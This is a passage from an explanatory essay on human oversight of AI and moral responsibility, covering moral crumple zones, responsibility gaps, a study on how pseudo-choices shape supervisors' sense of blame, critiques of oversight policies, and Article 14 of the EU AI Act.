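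Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong, and by the time newspapers reported the accidents, months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

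Tempe was such an accident. Within days, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. But Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report, and the case fits the idea only partly. Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who were trying to understand the plant from false information. The better complaint is that only she faced criminal charges. Her share of the blame did not reduce Uber's, because blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided.

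A missed moral decision may never make the news. If it does, it will probably be because somebody published the footage, and the supervisor will be identifiable from the shift record.

### Harm that nobody answers for

Other philosophers worry instead that nobody will be to blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn from experience create a "responsibility gap", because their makers and operators can't predict what the machines will do and so don't have enough control to be fairly blamed. He thought society would have to accept the gap or stop using such machines.

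In 2007, Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon killed soldiers who had surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and the officer who sent it out did not choose these. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

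One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict how it will turn out. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park doesn't know whom it will attack, but is plainly to blame if it attacks somebody. Similarly, a company that knowingly puts an unpredictable machine on the street can be held responsible for that choice. This reply is strong when the danger was broadly foreseeable, as it was in Tempe. It is weaker when the designers tested a system carefully and it then failed in a way that nobody had reason to imagine.

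Employers can also accept liability without being at fault. The law in many countries already makes them pay for harm their employees cause at work, and legislators could extend this to machines. That would compensate the man outside the clinic for the loss of his job. It would not satisfy someone who wants a guilty person punished, since there might not be one. The philosopher John Danaher calls this a "retribution gap".

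It can also be hard to hold anyone responsible when dozens of designers, managers and executives each made a small contribution. Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, several people can be responsible for the same risk if each had enough power, knowledge and self-control. Devitt treats military organisations themselves as morally responsible. Critics object that an organisation can't feel guilt, but people often blame companies, and companies can change their rules in response.

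Designers hope that a human supervisor will close the responsibility gap, but a supervisor who was overloaded or had no time is responsible only in name. In these cases, responsibility lies with the people who decided that one person should watch twelve drones, or who set the speed at 15 metres per second instead of 10. Unlike the supervisor, they had control and time to think.

### Feeling responsible

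In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how a supervisor's options affect how responsible they feel. 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather or a broken camera. After watching a video of each situation, they saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on their group, an AI system left all six available or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine situations, the correct action was always among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience at least one.

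Afterwards, people rated how far they agreed that they were responsible for the crash. Those with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the other three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Removing bad options also improved decisions only when it left the drone's supervisor with one action, and so nothing to decide. Cutting the options from six to two brought no significant improvement.

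Supervisors offered only one action could still reject it, but across all groups, supervisors rejected every action in under 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues think rejecting everything was a pseudo-option because it could not solve the drone's problem. Supervisors with only one action felt less responsible, but they did not hold the developer more responsible to compensate.

These ratings measure how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. Nobody in any group could have prevented the final crash, so by the control condition none of the 274 people was responsible for it. Yet those who had a choice of actions felt more responsible than those who did not. Some of them may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they had caused by choosing badly, which people who had only the correct action available could hardly have done. But the result at least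 suggests that appearing to have a choice affects how responsible people feel, whether or not the choice makes a difference.

An employer could exploit this by giving supervisors useless options, so that they would feel responsible and might readily accept the blame. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. Conversely, the supervisor who was watching football may feel no guilt and still be to blame. An investigator therefore can't learn much about what a supervisor could have done from whether they feel guilty.

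Whether supervisors feel responsible still matters for other reasons. The feeling may make them watch more carefully, but they may also suffer for years if they blame themselves for a death they could not have prevented. Devitt lists this kind of moral injury among the risks to soldiers who work with AI.

The study is limited because the drone was simulated, the participants were not trained supervisors, and the dangers were mostly practical. Its AI system also never removed the right answer in the first nine situations. If a system removed it one time in ten, people left with a single action would crash that often, and the case for giving them a choice would be much stronger.

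### What effective oversight takes

Sterz and colleagues set out to define when oversight works, by which they mean when it reduces risk. A supervisor must have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and also "fitting intentions", which means wanting to do the job properly. Since the first three make a person morally responsible, they summarise their definition in a formula:

*effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions*

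An overseer can be responsible without being effective. In one example, a racist who oversees a university's admissions system overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. The racist is to blame because they have power, knowledge and self-control.

Under the formula, a well-meaning supervisor in the "human moral decision maker" pattern who can't do the job effectively must lack power, knowledge or self-control, and so is not morally responsible unless the lack is their own fault. The more overloaded a supervisor is, the less responsible they are for what they miss. Overload, one of the pattern's drawbacks, therefore undermines human responsibility, one of its advantages.

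Some measures help with one condition and harm another. Having to justify decisions can make supervisors more attentive. But if they must write a report when they stop a drone and not when they let it film, they will stop it less often. A fairer rule would require reports on a random sample of both decisions. Conflicting roles also distort intentions, for instance when the same person must protect passers-by and catch as many thieves as possible. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions and suggests that making the work motivating and satisfying could encourage the right intentions.

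In their definition, Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions system need different kinds of oversight. An employer still has to decide how much is enough, and planted test cases could help. If careful, well-rested people catch only half of them, the employer can't blame one of those people for missing a real case.

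### Oversight as an excuse

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that governments adopt algorithms they should have rejected because everybody assumes people can oversee them.

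Much of the evidence comes from courts and policing. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which kept more people in jail. In London, police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations of a system's advice have not reliably helped, and have sometimes led people to trust wrong advice more.

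Green's clearest example of shifted blame is from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the software blamed sloppy work by the investigators. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but the department's leaders chose to use such a system.

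Green would require institutions to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable at all and to show with evidence that the planned oversight works. They could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. A police force that wanted drones to profile people, for example, would have to test its supervisors first rather than simply promise that a human would be watching.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that it would be a mistake to give up on oversight before working out what makes it effective. They point to cases in which people caught a system's errors, such as a child welfare agency whose staff overrode many mistaken risk scores, a result Green also acknowledges. Other research has found that people make more accurate decisions on some tasks when a system gives them a short list of answers that very probably includes the right one.

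Green's evidence also mostly concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Algorithms are often better at these than the people who check them. A moral supervisor instead has to judge whether a match of 0.87 justifies filming the man outside a clinic, and can do this without being better than the drone at estimating whether he is the thief. Green agrees that decisions which call for discretion should stay mainly with people. But people who use algorithms tend to give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises, so a match score on the screen could still draw the supervisor's attention away from the clinic.

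Another part of Green's argument would hold even if supervisors were perfect. If it is wrong for the police to profile people from the air at all, careful supervision makes the practice look respectable and harder to oppose. This is a good reason to decide whether to have the drones before discussing who should supervise them. It doesn't justify leaving them unsupervised once they are in use, which Green doesn't want either.

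### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

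- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

The last two items on the list require causal power, and the others mostly concern knowledge. Sterz and colleagues note that the list barely addresses the supervisor's intentions and covers a system's output but not its input. Awareness of automation bias is a weak protection, since training and instructions don't prevent the bias. Monitoring for anomalies doesn't help much either, because a drone that films the wrong man isn't malfunctioning. A supervisor would instead have to start from the general aim of protecting fundamental rights.

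Article 14 of the EU AI Act puts the main duty for human oversight on the company that provides the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article makes the supervisor answerable for every missed decision. The Act also doesn't define "effective" oversight, so standards bodies and eventually courts will have to work out whether one person can effectively oversee twelve drones. The Act doesn't apply to purely military systems.

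As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the first group of high-risk systems was due to come under them on 2 August 2026, but that an amendment took effect six days earlier and postponed this. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are:

| Date | Systems | Example |
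|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Those used in areas listed in Annex III, such as law enforcement, recruitment and education | Software that police use to profile suspects |
| 2 August 2028 | Safety components and products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | A surgical robot |

The dates are fixed, so they will not move again just because the technical standards are late. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the amendment keeps the requirement for competent overseers. But systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for those meant for public authorities. A private hospital that buys a surgical robot in early 2028 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying.
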